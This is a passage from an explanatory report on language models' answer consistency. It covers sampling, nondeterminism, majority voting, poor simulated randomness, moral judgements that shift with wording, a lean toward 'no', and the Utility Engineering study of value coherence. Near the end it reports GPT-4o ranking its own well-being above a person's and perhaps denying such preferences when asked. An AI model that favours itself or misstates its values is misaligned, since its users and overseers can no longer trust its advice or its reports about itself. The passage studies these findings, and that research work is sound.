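The choice of method also affects how consistent a model appears. For five of the six models, the written answers varied less than the first letters when the order of the options changed. The follow-up *Look at the Text* (2024) also found written answers more robust, except where they already matched the first letter. Those models are now old, and larger ones showed less disagreement even then, but the problem has not gone away. In Buchanan and Foster's tests, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other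 than the permitted letters, even though the prompt asked for only a letter and ended with "I choose Option".

### How reasoning changes the probability

If the model reasons before it answers, its first token usually has no direct bearing on the verdict. The probability of an answer becomes a sum over all the reasoning texts r that the model might write:

P(answer) = Σᵣ P(r) × P(answer | r).

Suppose the model can reason about the brother's question in three ways. It starts from the brother's interests with probability 0.4 and answers "yes". It starts from the patient's privacy with probability 0.3 or from the law with probability 0.3, and answers "no" in both cases. In repeated runs at T = 1, it answers "no" about 60% of the time.

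The probability of the final word in a single run gives a very different impression. Whichever verdict the model reaches, that word may have a probability of 0.99, because the model has already written reasons that match it. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flipping Against All Odds* that the scores then reflect the probability of an answer given the reasoning before it. There are too many possible texts for researchers to add up all their probabilities, so they estimate the split from complete runs. For the same reason, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit that compares models' confidence with their accuracy, warns that its own first-token measures do not give the probability of a reasoning model's final answer.

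Lowering the temperature preserves a model's leaning when the answer is a single token, but it can reverse the leaning when the model reasons first. Suppose the opening token determines which of the three lines of reasoning the model follows. At T = 0.5, the lead of "no" shrinks to 53 against 47. At zero temperature, the model always takes the most probable opening, which leads to "yes", even though "yes" is the less probable verdict.

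In practice the opening may matter less than in this example. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) tested models by forcing them to begin with each of the 20 most probable first tokens in turn. Gemma 4, a recent Google model, gave nearly all its probability to one opening, but its final answers were correct about equally often with each of the 20. In a model without post-training, accuracy fell from 70 per cent with the most probable opening to 55 per cent with the twentieth. These tasks had right answers on which good lines of reasoning converge, whereas competent reasoning about a value-laden question may lead to different verdicts.

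### Why answers vary at zero temperature

At zero temperature the software makes no random draw, so the same prompt should always give the same text, but on real servers it often does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which a large Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at zero temperature. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

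All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's date of birth. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

The variation comes from rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long addition depends on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but starting with 10²⁰, subtracting 10²⁰, and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition. The number of people using the service at that moment can therefore change the scores slightly.

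Such tiny differences can change a token only when the two highest scores are nearly equal. This is bound to happen somewhere in a long text, and every later token then depends on the changed text. Different texts can still contain the same verdict, and both statements about Feynman's birthplace are true. The risk is greater for reasoning models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of reasoning, which affects how many answers are correct. Changing the number or version of the graphics processors also changed the replies.

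The probabilities can vary between identical requests. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) studied ChatGPT as a marker of academic work. In one call, ChatGPT gave a 90 per cent probability to a score of three stars and 10 per cent to four. In another call with the same query, the probabilities were 82 and 18 per cent. The written score was three stars both times, but a similar shift might well have changed it if the probabilities had been close to even, such as 51 and 49 per cent.

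Engineers can remove this source of variation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, adopted these routines and cut the average slowdown to about 34 per cent. But removing the rounding differences does not improve stability, because a small rewording would still reverse the model's 51-to-49 verdict, and would do so on every server.

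### What majority voting mends

A common remedy for erratic answers is to ask the same question several times and take the majority answer. For the earlier example of a model that gives the right answer, "no", in eight runs out of ten, a majority vote over three independent runs cuts the chance of bad advice from 20 per cent to about 10 per cent, and a vote over eleven runs cuts it to about 1 per cent.

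Voting helps because the model already favoured the right answer. If it wrongly says "yes" in 60 per cent of runs, a vote over eleven runs raises the chance of a wrong verdict to about 75 per cent, and a vote over 101 runs to 98 per cent. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, express the same limit as a general formula for repeated, separate calls to a model:

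expected error after N calls = fixed mismatch + noise proportional to 1 / √N.

Making four times as many calls halves the noise, but making more calls doesn't reduce the fixed mismatch. The formula describes how closely a model's answers match a requested distribution, though votes behave the same way.

Majority voting helps little when a model's answers are split almost evenly. If the model chooses one of two answers 51 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 runs will favour that answer only about 58 per cent of the time. Voting also does not reduce the effects of wording and option order if every run uses the same prompt. Using several wordings and both orders of the options across the runs reduces these effects, provided that they favour different answers.

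With reasoning models, voting has an advantage over zero temperature. In the example with three lines of reasoning, zero temperature always gave "yes", but a vote over many runs at T = 1 would settle on "no", because it adds up the lines that lead to the same verdict. The clinic should also keep the vote count, because the doctor has much more reason to reconsider a verdict that won by six votes to five than one that won by eleven to none. If the assistant can send e-mails, the vote has to take place before it acts.

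### Coins, dice and requested randomness

Since a program normally draws each token at random, one might expect language models to be good at simulating coin tosses. A model would only have to give "heads" and "tails" equal scores. A model that always answers "heads" would pass any test of consistency, but it would fail at this task because its answer never varies.

Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, asked several models to flip a fair coin at least 100 times each. At a temperature of 1, GPT-4 answered "heads" in 89 per cent of replies, and Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma did so every time. People who imagine a coin toss also favour heads, but they choose it only about 80 per cent of the time. Raising the temperature to 1.5 lowered Gemma's share of heads to 79 per cent, but Llama 3's only to 97 per cent. Above 1.5, the replies became too garbled to read.

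The models were also asked for 20 flips in one reply. A fair coin changes sides 3.5 times on average in eight flips, but most models changed sides about five times, even at higher temperatures. People also alternate too often, though usually less than the models did. Word order in the prompt also affected the results. Qwen 2 began with heads in 47 per cent of sequences when the prompt mentioned heads first, and in 91 per cent when it mentioned tails first.

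Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4o's sampling probabilities by calling it 200 times for each task, at a temperature of 1. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78 per cent of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52 per cent. They then asked for A with a probability of 70 per cent and B with 30 per cent, and it answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time, so the instruction clearly affected its answers. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it correctly gave 70 and 30.

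Raising the temperature doesn't help. Under the temperature formula, a 70-to-30 split requires the gap between the two scores, divided by the temperature, to equal the natural logarithm of 70/30, which is about 0.85. On some tasks the gap between the top two scores was 14 or more, so the temperature would have to be at least 16.5, but users can set it no higher than 2.

Post-training appears to make this worse. Jang and colleagues measured, at each stage of OLMo 2's training, the share of probability that would have to move to match the requested distribution. It rose from 24 per cent after pre-training to 32, 41 and 44 per cent after three further stages. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares models before and after training on instructions, and finds that the choice of numbers became less even in all 15 usable pairs. These results fit the way post-training rewards each reply separately. Models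 were also unreliable before post-training.

In their larger study, Zhao and colleagues tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 probability distributions, collecting 1,000 numbers for each in two ways. When models produced all 1,000 in one reply, the best passed a statistical test on 40 per cent of the distributions and the median model on 7 per cent. When each number came from a separate call, ten of the eleven models passed on none. Within one reply, a model can use the numbers it has already given to correct the balance, which it can't do across separate calls.

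The failure also occurs in practical tasks. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions each, one per call, with the correct answer equally likely to be A, B, C or D. GPT-4o made B the correct answer in 46.8 per cent of its questions and D in 5.5 per cent, so a student who noticed the pattern could do well without knowing any medicine.

*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 448 tasks, some of which described a random process without naming the distribution. A model passed a task if a statistical test could not distinguish 100 of its answers from the true distribution. No model passed more than 40 per cent of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed about 15 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 5 per cent, while a much smaller Qwen model passed nearly 18 per cent. Greater general ability evidently does not make a model better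 at matching a distribution, and reasoning raised the scores only somewhat.

Results also depend on the form of the task. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), some models asked to toss a coin gave heads and tails nearly equally often in one language but almost always gave the same side in another. When asked for a random four-digit PIN, most models in the study chose nearly evenly among the 10,000 possibilities.

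Xiao and colleagues tested how much prompting can help. They asked four models to output a 0 or a 1 with a stated probability, and phrased the request in four ways. They used 101 probabilities from 0 to 1, with 100 calls for each. When the prompt stated only the probability of a 1, Llama 3.1 missed the target by an average of 25 percentage points. Its best phrasing, which stated both probabilities, cut the error to 12 points. A true random source would miss by about 3 points with 100 draws. The best phrasing differed from model to model, and longer reasoning did not reliably help.

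A different procedure worked better. An ordinary program tossed a fair coin, and the model decided whether to accept the result. If the model rejected it, the program tossed again. To get a 1 with probability 0.7, for example, the model should accept every 1 and accept a 0 three times out of seven. Averaged over the phrasings, this procedure cut Llama 3.1's error from about 20 points to 6. The model's decisions were still biased, but part of the randomness now came from the program's coin.

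These experiments limit what we can infer about a model's confidence from how often it gives an answer. A model might estimate a 70 per cent chance that the brother finds out when asked for a number, yet answer "yes, he will" in all of a hundred runs. The repetition would not mean that it considered the outcome certain. Repeating the same answer is useful in most decisions. A doctor, for example, wants the better-supported verdict every time, not in 70 per cent of consultations.

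A model asked to choose at random may systematically favour one option. This is a problem when a fair decision requires a lottery, for example when two equally urgent patients need the last appointment. Zhao and colleagues describe the usual workaround, in which the model writes code that calls a random number generator.

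## Does a model give the same moral answer when the same question is put differently?

The clinic can't learn how its assistant would answer "Should the doctor keep quiet?" by repeatedly asking "Should the doctor tell the brother?" Several research teams have tested whether models give the same answer to a moral question when its wording, the order of the options or the form of the reply changes. Their main results range from models being about as consistent as people to models contradicting themselves in 78 per cent of comparisons.

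### Telling an unsure model from an inconsistent one

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) built a survey called MoralChoice and gave it to 28 models, from a Google model with 80 million parameters to GPT-4. In 687 of its scenarios, one of two actions is clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian instead of hitting him. Neither action is clearly better in the other 680, such as one in which a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die.

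The researchers put each scenario in six forms, using three question templates and listing the two actions in both orders. One template asked for the letter A or B, another asked the model to repeat the action it chose, and a third asked it to compare the two actions. The researchers drew five or ten answers to each form at a temperature of 1 and used a program to match each answer to an action.

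They measured uncertainty by entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each action. With two actions, entropy is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it splits evenly. It follows from their definitions that

total uncertainty = average uncertainty within a form + inconsistency between forms,

where the last term measures how far the answers to each form depart from the average over all six. Three invented models, each answering the doctor's question in six forms, show the difference:

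| Model | "No" in three forms | "No" in the other three | Total uncertainty | Within a form | Between forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Inconsistent | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Some of both | 90% | 50% | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

A tester who pooled all the answers could not tell the unsure model from the inconsistent one, since both answer "no" half the time. The doctor should treat them differently, because the unsure model's answers suggest that the case is hard, while the inconsistent model's advice depends on how she words the question.

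In the clear cases, most of the 28 models chose the commonsense action, but six of the smallest were much less certain. The two measures suggest different reasons for this. Three small OpenAI models gave firm answers to each form of a question, but their answers changed with the order of the actions or the template, perhaps because the models did not fully understand the instructions. The small models from Google and BigScience were similarly unsure across all forms.

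Most models were also unsure about the ambiguous cases, as one would hope. But seven, including GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, favoured one action by about 80 to 20 on average. GPT-4, the two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also agreed closely with one another, and all four leaned strongly towards refusing to help the mother die. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences gave these models their leanings. If so, a model's firm answer to a dilemma may reflect its training more than the dilemma itself.

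Some of the measured uncertainty may come from models that did not answer, because the researchers recorded an even split whenever a model gave no valid reply to a form of the question.

### Paraphrases, topics, reply formats and languages

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, tested eight chat models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and five base models, which had gone through pre-training only. They compared answers in four ways:

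- **Paraphrases:** whether a model gives the same answer when a question about the morality of euthanasia begins "In your view" instead of "Do you think".
- **Topics:** whether a model that calls euthanasia morally acceptable also wants it to be legal.
- **Reply formats:** whether a model that picks "yes" from a list also argues for "yes" in an open answer.
- **Languages:** whether the answer stays the same in English, Chinese, German and Japanese.

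Agreement between answers to different questions on the same topic is closer to coherence than to consistency, because a person can think euthanasia is wrong and still want the law to allow it. Moore and colleagues therefore expected less agreement between these answers than between answers to paraphrases of the same question.

The dataset has 8,005 questions on 335 topics, including translations. Without translations, it has 3,793 questions on 180 topics. Each question appears in five wordings, so about 760 of these are distinct. GPT-4 generated the topics, questions and paraphrases, and labelled each topic controversial or uncontroversial. The researchers reviewed the English paraphrases, and annotators they hired broadly agreed with GPT-4's labels.

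For multiple-choice questions, the team read the probabilities of the option letters and calculated how far the answers to related prompts lay from their common centre. A score of 0 means the probabilities never changed. With two options, a switch from certain support to certain opposition scores about 0.46.

On American topics in English, Llama 3's average inconsistency within a topic was 0.19, compared with 0.29 for the human participants. Large models were also at least as consistent as people across paraphrases. Most chat models were somewhat less consistent in open-ended answers than in multiple-choice ones.

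Consistency varied widely between topics, which the averages don't show. Llama 3 scored 0 on women's rights but about 0.4 on euthanasia, which is close to a complete reversal. It was more than twice as consistent within uncontroversial topics, such as Thanksgiving, as within controversial ones. For GPT-4o, the difference was only about 17 per cent.

Base models were generally more consistent than the chat models built from them, although Llama 3 was an exception on paraphrases. Llama 3's base model averaged 0.12 within topics and never scored above 0.20. Moore and colleagues could not determine the cause because the developers had not published the post-training data. A base model may give both sides of every question nearly equal probability, in which case it would score well because its answers barely change, without favouring either side.

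### How the answer format changes the result

Researchers often give models opinion surveys to see whether they share the values of one culture more than another. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether such results hold when the survey's format changes. It used five large models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters and Mistral Large.

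In one experiment, models answered 180 questions from international surveys. The researchers reversed the answer scale to begin with "not at all important" instead of "very important", and asked for either a number or the full text of the answer. They converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average shift. It often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between the 15 countries in the survey data. A study that found a model closer to Japan than to Germany might therefore have found something different if the scale had been reversed.

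In another experiment, models rated 600 pairs of job application letters. Each pair was one letter that GPT-4o had rewritten in two opposed tones, such as individualist and collectivist. Switching between four-, five- and six-point rating scales significantly shifted the ratings on five of the six cultural dimensions tested. Three other changes each significantly shifted the ratings on three dimensions: rating the letters separately instead of side by side, giving reasons first, and answering as a career coach or job applicant instead of a hiring manager. The number of points on the scale has nothing to do with a letter's quality, though a coach and a manager might look for different things in a letter.

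Khan and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries. When the scale had a neutral midpoint, the model chose it every time. Without the midpoint, it ranked some countries above others. The ranking might reflect a slight real preference, or it might appear only because the model had no way to decline. We can't tell which by comparing the two formats.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the options' labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' responses. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements, which relied on a single presentation, do not hold. Changing the order of the options can also reverse how models rank moral principles.

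### Three prompts within one moral theory

A model might change its verdict because different wordings lead it to apply different moral theories. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tried to rule this out by keeping the theory fixed. They wrote four scenarios, each with three prompts that appealed to duty, three to outcomes and three to character. Three fairly small open models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, answered all 36 prompts.

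The researchers, assisted by Google's Gemini, translated the 108 replies into statements of modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permitted. They then looked for contradictions between replies to prompts from the same theory. Three prompts give three pairs of replies, so the three models together produced nine pairs for each scenario and theory. The fractions reported for each model correspond to the following numbers of conflicting pairs:

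| Scenario | Duty | Outcomes | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to a mother with dementia about her husband's death | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Dividing library funds between large and small branches | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Funding care for dying children or a screening clinic | 2 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Dismissing a remorseful employee | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

The abstract's figure of 78 per cent comes from the top left cell of the table, where seven of nine pairs conflict. Over the whole table, 19 of 108 pairs conflict, or about 18 per cent.

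Even that number is hard to interpret, because the prompts differ in more than wording. In the dementia case, one prompt says that lying to the mother violates a universal duty and asks whether "this" is morally correct. Another says that telling her the truth puts a rigid rule above the duty to protect her, and asks the same question. The prompts ask about opposite acts and argue for opposite conclusions. A model that agreed with both would be deferring to the user's argument, which is a different fault from changing its answer when a question is reworded.

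Some of the contradictions also depend on how the researchers translated the replies into logic. Llama called giving funds to small library branches "morally justifiable" and "morally correct", which they recorded as an obligation. In another reply, it described favouring busy branches as possibly justifiable too. The two replies conflict only if the first meant that funding the small branches was compulsory, not just permissible.

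Each model also answered each prompt only once, so some conflicts might have appeared even between two runs of the same prompt.

### Answering "no" to a question and its opposite

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, gave models and people the same dilemmas. In the first study, as Dolan (2025) describes it in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 people from a representative American sample faced 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger preference for doing nothing, called omission bias, than the people did.

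In a second study, with 474 new participants, the researchers rewrote the dilemmas in logically equivalent versions. Most models leaned towards answering "no", whatever "no" meant in that version. Suppose the clinic's assistant answers "yes" in 30 per cent of runs when the doctor asks whether to tell the brother. If she asks whether to keep quiet, it should answer "yes" in the other 70 per cent. If it answers "yes" in only 40 per cent, reversing the question has doubled the share of runs in which it favours telling him, from 30 to 60 per cent.

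*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* reports a third study, which had 491 participants and used everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, reversing the question shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average. The shift for the four models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

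The article also reports omission bias in questions about helping others, such as whether to leave a job that one hates but that benefits many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

Omission bias may not be an inconsistency. Many people think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, so for them a question about acting can deserve a different answer from one about not acting. That view does not justify a model answering "no" both when asked whether to tell the brother and when asked whether to keep quiet, because the doctor has to do one or the other.

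The last study compared versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the two biases. Dolan reports that the chat version showed both strongly, while the pre-trained version and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not. This suggests that training for chat introduces the biases, although the comparison covers only one family of models. Base models were also more consistent in most of Moore and colleagues' tests, which used a different measure.

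The lean towards "no" also appears outside moral dilemmas. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models tend to agree, as people do in surveys, and found that they instead favour "no", whether that means agreeing or disagreeing. When the researchers replaced neutral options labelled A and B with "yes" and "no" in English, the number of replies equivalent to B rose by 31 to 203 per cent, depending on the model. The options still meant the same thing, which suggests that the word "no" was a cause.

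### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Much of the disagreement between Moore and colleagues and Khan and colleagues may come from what each team recorded. Moore and colleagues compared probabilities, so a small shift counted as small. Khan and colleagues took written answers at a temperature of 0, where a small shift can reverse every answer, as with the 51-to-49 verdict. Comparing probabilities shows more accurately how far the model shifted, but the user sees only the answer. Moore and colleagues' method also depends on the probabilities of the option letters matching what the model would have written, and in earlier tests of first tokens that match was unreliable in smaller models.

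The studies also changed different things. Moore and colleagues paraphrased the questions but kept the answer options, whereas Khan and colleagues kept most questions the same and changed the answer options. A model can be consistent under one kind of change but not the other, so both sets of results may be correct. Nokhiz and colleagues added arguments to their prompts, which is a much stronger intervention than either.

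How consistent a model appears also depends on which result is quoted. Llama 3 looks consistent on women's rights but inconsistent on euthanasia. The 78 per cent in *Incoherent by Design?* is the worst of 12 cells.

Model size explains part of the difference. Moore and colleagues found that Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters favoured options based on their order, while most of the larger models did not. Nokhiz and colleagues tested only models of up to about 20 billion parameters, so their results provide little evidence about the largest ones. But size alone doesn't remove format effects, since Khan and colleagues found them in some of the largest models of the time.

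### Where the comparison with people is fair

People are not perfectly consistent either. Khan and colleagues note that researchers have long known that the design of a rating scale influences human ratings, and that people judge two options differently when they see them side by side than when they see them one at a time. It would be unreasonable to expect a model's answers never to vary. To show that models are less consistent than people, a study has to give both the same questions with the same changes and score their answers the same way.

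Khan and colleagues' benchmark of 0.114 does not meet this condition, because it measures how much people in different countries differ from one another, not how much the same people would change their answers if someone reversed the scale. That change might be smaller or larger than 0.114.

Cheung and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, because people and models answered the same dilemmas in the same versions. Their results support the claim that these models leaned towards "no", while people as a group did not. The results don't establish that an individual person is more consistent than a model, because if half the participants leaned towards "yes" and half towards "no", the average would be near zero even though each of them was inconsistent.

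Moore and colleagues had 81 people each answer every paraphrase of a question and, in a separate test, had 84 people each answer several questions on one topic. A person gave a single answer each time, so switching from "yes" to "no" counted as a complete reversal. A model that moved from 60 per cent "yes" to 40 per cent received only a small fraction of that inconsistency score, which makes the models look more consistent by comparison. But people who see several wordings in one sitting can remember their first answer and repeat it, which a model questioned in separate conversations cannot do. The finding that large models are as consistent as people is therefore uncertain, and it covers only controversial American topics in English. The study reports no human results for translations or open answers.

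In a clinic, a model's average bias toward one answer may matter more than the size of its individual inconsistencies. Inconsistent doctors will err in different directions, and a colleague may notice. But if thousands of doctors consult one model that tends to answer "no", the same bias affects all of them.

### What has been repeated on models of 2026

A large retest on recent models is available for only one of these effects, the lean towards "no". In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) ran 1.35 million trials with 20 dilemmas on ten leading models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Scherrer, Moore, Khan, Nokhiz and their colleagues tested older models, although Nokhiz and colleagues published in 2026.

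A model may answer "no" to "Do you approve?" because it tends to pick the word "no", because it tends to pick the second option, or because it disapproves. The usual test reverses the question and produces a single number, which cannot separate these explanations. Huang therefore varied the direction of the question, the order of the options and the answer labels separately. Huang also used a graded scale, with no yes-or-no format, to measure each model's position independently.

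Biases from the form of the reply were widespread but differed between models. The largest apparent preferences for "yes" or "no" came almost entirely from the word and its position. In several of the newest models, by contrast, reversing the question barely changed the overall results, so they would have passed the usual test, but the finer design showed a bias toward the verdict itself of up to 0.42 on Huang's scale. Effects in opposite directions can cancel out in a simple test. Asking the models to reason changed these biases but did not remove them.

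A very decisive model can also look more robust than it is, so Huang estimates decisiveness separately from susceptibility to framing. Suppose a change of wording cuts the lead of "no" over "yes" in the model's scores by 1 point. If the lead was 5, the formula that turns scores into probabilities gives only a slight fall in the probability of "no", from 99.3 to 98.2 per cent. If the lead was 0.5, the probability falls from 62 to 38 per cent, which reverses the advice. This may be one reason Llama 3 seemed so much steadier on uncontroversial topics. It could be just as sensitive to wording there but have leads too large for the wording to overturn.

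Huang also let the models state their decisions in free text and had a separate model record the verdict. Two families of recording models agreed on 99.3 per cent of the replies that both scored, and never assigned opposite verdicts. The recorded verdicts also matched the graded measure well, with a median correlation of 0.87. The clinic could test its assistant this way to avoid the influence of answer labels and their order. It would still have to ask both whether the doctor should tell the brother and whether she should keep quiet.

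## Do a model's choices reveal one system of values?

A model might give the doctor the same answer however she words her question, but still rank privacy above honesty in her case and below it in the next. To find out whether it has a general ranking of what matters, researchers have to compare its answers to many different questions. The best-known attempt is *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. The paper later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They conclude that large models have coherent value systems and that some of these values are disturbing. GPT-4o, for example, seemed to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American ones.

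### How forced choices become utilities

The researchers assembled 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, ranging from the trivial, such as receiving a kayak, to the enormous, such as an asteroid devastating the Earth or global poverty falling by 10 per cent. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They did this with 18 open and 5 commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2.

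In most experiments, the researchers gave the model each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, then swapped the order of the two outcomes and asked again. Suppose a model picks the kayak over $10 in nine of ten runs when the kayak comes first, and in seven of ten when it comes second. Across both orders, the model picks the kayak 80 per cent of the time.

With 500 outcomes, there are 124,750 possible pairs, and testing them all would take too many queries. The researchers therefore tested a random selection first, estimated the utilities, and then focused on pairs whose estimated utilities were close or that included outcomes they had rarely tested.

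An ordinary utility function gives each outcome one number, and the outcome with the higher number always wins. That can't describe a model that picks the kayak 80 per cent of the time. The researchers used a Thurstonian model instead, in which each outcome's utility is a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². For each comparison, we can imagine drawing one value at random from each curve and choosing the outcome with the higher value. The probability that x wins is then

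P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the square root is 1 and the probability is Φ(1), or 0.84. If both variances are 2, the square root is 2 and the probability falls to Φ(0.5), or 0.69, because the curves overlap more.

A program searches for the mean and variance for each outcome that best reproduce the model's choices. The fit tests coherence because these two numbers per outcome must account for thousands of comparisons, including some the program did not use in the search. If the choices were full of cycles, no set of numbers would fit them well. The unused comparisons are new pairs of the same outcomes, so the test does not cover new outcomes.

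### What the larger models' choices have in common

The utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also produced fewer cycles. The researchers drew random sets of three outcomes and calculated the probability of a cycle, which fell below 1 per cent for the largest models. Tossing a coin for every pair would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular.

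The 1 per cent figure is weaker evidence of a single system of values than it looks, because most random sets of three outcomes are easy to rank. Ranking a kayak, a cure for a disease and an asteroid strike, for example, doesn't require a refined system of values. The figure also describes choices averaged over both orders of the options, which may remove cycles that a user would encounter. Ajayi and colleagues have since used the same outcomes for a stricter test.

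Mazeika and colleagues also looked for more specific signs of coherence, in one experiment by adding lotteries, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 50 per cent chance of nothing. If $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, a coherent chooser should give this lottery a utility of 0.5, the average of the two. Larger models came closer to such averages, even when the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should match the average utility of a win by each possible Democratic candidate.

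Another experiment tested whether models value some outcomes as a means to others. In 20 invented scenarios, one starting point was more likely than another to lead to a good result. For example, working hard makes a promotion more likely. The larger the model, the more closely the value it gave a starting point followed from the values it gave the possible results. When the researchers reversed the links, so that hard work made promotion less likely, the pattern broke down. This is good evidence that the models' choices reflected how the world works and that the fitting method alone did not produce the pattern.

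The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts the mean and variance of an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity while it processes that outcome. In larger models, the probe predicted choices nearly as well as the directly fitted utilities did. So the activity contains information about how the outcome ranks before the model compares it with anything. The probe doesn't show that the model uses this information, as the last of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for ascribing a belief requires.

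In the most natural of the experiments, models answered freely. One question asked which one painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. The researchers had separately estimated the utility of saving each of ten paintings. The largest models named the highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time, while Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters did so 36.6 per cent of the time. Guessing would succeed 10 per cent of the time, so the utilities clearly have some predictive power, though they fail to predict nearly four in ten of the largest models' answers.

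A model's answer about an imaginary fire has no consequences for the model, so it shows only a stated preference. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which studies models' choices between real tasks, classes the work of Mazeika and colleagues as a test of stated preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits the same kind of utilities and tests whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly.

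Larger models also agreed more with one another. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train the models on much of the same text. If so, the models could be judging the outcomes or imitating what people write about them. A system that only predicted what most people would write would also produce an orderly ranking, and a better predictor would produce a more orderly one.

The ranking is easy to change, whatever its source. The researchers had Llama 3.3 play the members of a citizens' assembly, with profiles based on American census data, and recorded how they voted on pairs of outcomes. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama on those votes. Its agreement with the assembly on new pairs rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. But after training, its free answers matched its highest-ranked option in only 30 per cent of cases, slightly less often than before.

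### How many lives equal one life

The most widely discussed results are the "exchange rates", which compare how many units of one good are worth as much to a model as one unit of another. To calculate them, the researchers created outcomes with different quantities, such as the number of people from a given country whom someone saves from a terminal illness. They estimated the utility of each outcome as before and then fitted a curve for each good X:

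U(N units of X) = a × ln(N) + b,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The number a measures how much the utility rises as the quantity grows, and b is the utility of a single unit. The researchers left out any good whose utilities did not lie close to such a curve.

The exchange rate follows from setting two curves equal. If a is the same for American and Japanese lives, then

American lives per Japanese life = exp( (b for Japan − b for the United States) / a ).

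Suppose b is 0.46 higher for Japan than for the United States. If a is 1, one Japanese life equals about 1.6 American lives. If a is 0.2, it equals about 10. An extreme exchange rate can therefore arise because a model's choices strongly favour one group, or because they depend little on how many people are involved. In this example, with variances of 0.5, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 68 per cent of the time, which is a real bias but a far weaker one than "ten to one" suggests.

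Mazeika and colleagues report that, in GPT-4o's choices, one Japanese life is worth about ten American lives, and one atheist life is worth about ten Christian lives. They add that the model might deny these preferences if asked directly. They also describe GPT-4o as selfish because it ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

### The same choice with its cost stated

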